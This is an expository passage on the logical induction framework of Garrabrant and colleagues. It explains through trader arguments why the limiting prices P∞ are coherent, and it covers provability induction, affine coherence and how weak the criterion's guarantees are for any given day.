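Garrabrant and colleagues note that their proof that P∞ is coherent restates the standard Dutch book arguments in terms of traders. Suppose that P∞ breaks one of the three rules of coherence. Since prices converge, the daily prices also break the rule by at least some fixed margin from some day on. The deductive process also eventually establishes the relevant logical fact. A trader waits until both have happened. It doesn't need to calculate when that will be, because the criterion covers all efficient traders, including one whose program already contains the right day.

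For the first rule, suppose that the price of a theorem converges to 90 cents. Once the price stays below 95 cents, a trader that buys a share every day gains more than 5 cents a day in every plausible world. For the second rule, suppose that the price of a refutable sentence converges to 10 cents. Once the price stays above 5 cents, a trader that sells a share every day keeps more than 5 cents each time.

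The rule for exclusive sentences takes two traders, one for when the price of the disjunction is too high and one for when it is too low. Suppose φ costs 30 cents, ψ costs 40 and "φ or ψ" costs 80. The first trader sells a share of the disjunction for 80 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for 70. If one of the two sentences is true, the share of that sentence is worth the dollar the trader owes on the disjunction. If neither is true, the trader owes nothing. Either way the trader keeps 10 cents, and it can repeat the trades every day.

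If the disjunction costs 60 cents instead, the other trader buys it, sells φ and ψ for 70 cents, and again gains 10 cents. The waiting matters here because the trader would be down 90 cents in any still-plausible world where φ and ψ are both true.

These arguments also work for sentences that PA never decides. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two unprovable sentences φ and ψ, such as Con(PA) and its negation, for which "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If these prices last, the trader can repeat the purchase and exploit the market.

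The comparison with a real market is loose, because no proof of φ or ψ will ever oblige anyone to pay. The profit is only a valuation on which all the plausible worlds agree. If the test did not count this kind of profit, it could not make the probabilities of undecidable sentences coherent.

P∞ therefore obeys all three rules, and Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from Gaifman's 1964 theorem that it gives a probability measure over the completions of PA. P∞ is also limit-computable, and Mercier and colleagues rule out any lower complexity for a coherent distribution over PA.

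### What the test adds before the limit

The test also covers the kind of mistake that limit coherence allows. Suppose prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can't prove this in general. For each n, let φn be the sentence "prg(n) = 0 or prg(n) = 1 or prg(n) = 2". PA proves each φn, since a record of the program's run on input n serves as a proof. The run may be extremely long, even though φn itself is quick to write down.

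A theorem called provability induction states that Pn(φn) tends to 1 for every efficiently computable list of theorems. A logical inductor is therefore nearly certain of φn by day n once n is large enough, even if the deductive process doesn't reach φn until day 2^n or much later. If Pn(φn) did not tend to 1, the price of φn on day n would be below some fixed level under $1, say 90 cents, for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the deductive process confirmed the sentence, and then buy the next. It would earn at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at risk. The waits might be enormous, but the criterion doesn't limit how long a trader may take.

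A "day" in these results is a step in the sequence, and each step may take the algorithm a vast amount of computation. For some programs, running prg(n) directly would be faster than calculating Pn. But the theorem holds for every program of this kind, including those that run far longer than the algorithm. For those, the algorithm assigns φn a probability near 1 before prg(n) could finish running.

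The prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" on day n must add up to nearly $1 when n is large. If they were 20, 30 and 40 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents, and exactly one would turn out to be worth $1. Provability induction doesn't apply to the three claims separately, because none of them is a theorem for every n.

The general result is called affine coherence. Let Sn be a weighted sum of sentences, such as the sum of the three claims about prg(n). We require that the sums be efficiently computable and that their weights stay bounded. A completion gives Sn a value by counting true sentences as 1 and false ones as 0, while P∞ and Pn give it values by using their probabilities. The theorem then states that

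lim inf (lowest value in any completion) ≤ lim inf P∞(Sn) ≤ lim inf Pn(Sn),

where "lim inf" is the greatest lower bound that a sequence respects in the long run, up to an error that shrinks to 0. The matching inequalities hold for upper bounds. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for every n, for example, their prices on day n add up to nearly 3 in the long run, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

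Affine coherence and limit coherence together imply inductive coherence. The first and third conditions are special cases of affine coherence. For the second, suppose that each φn provably implies the next. Then P∞(φn) never decreases as n grows, so it converges, and by affine coherence Pn(φn) converges to the same limit.

Logical inductors also price claims about the digits of pi. Suppose the digits on a list are so far out that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out places where a 7 is more or less common than one in ten. The price of "this digit is a 7" then tends to 10 cents. If it kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could buy at that price and earn about 5 cents per share on average.

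### How weak the guarantees are

All of these results hold for large enough n, but none specifies how large. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general bound is computable. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. Then for any φ, we could search for a proof and, in parallel, for a day on which the price violates one of these bounds. The first search succeeds if φ is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because a logical inductor's limiting belief is 1 only for theorems. We could therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no program can do.

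A logical inductor also remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to 0 on day 23. Roughly, this is because trades on those days can add only a bounded amount to a trader's winnings, and exploitation requires unbounded winnings. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular day. Even the reasoner who spends 999 days certain of both prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1 could be a logical inductor, as long as that reasoner makes the same mistake about prg(n) on day n for only finitely many n.
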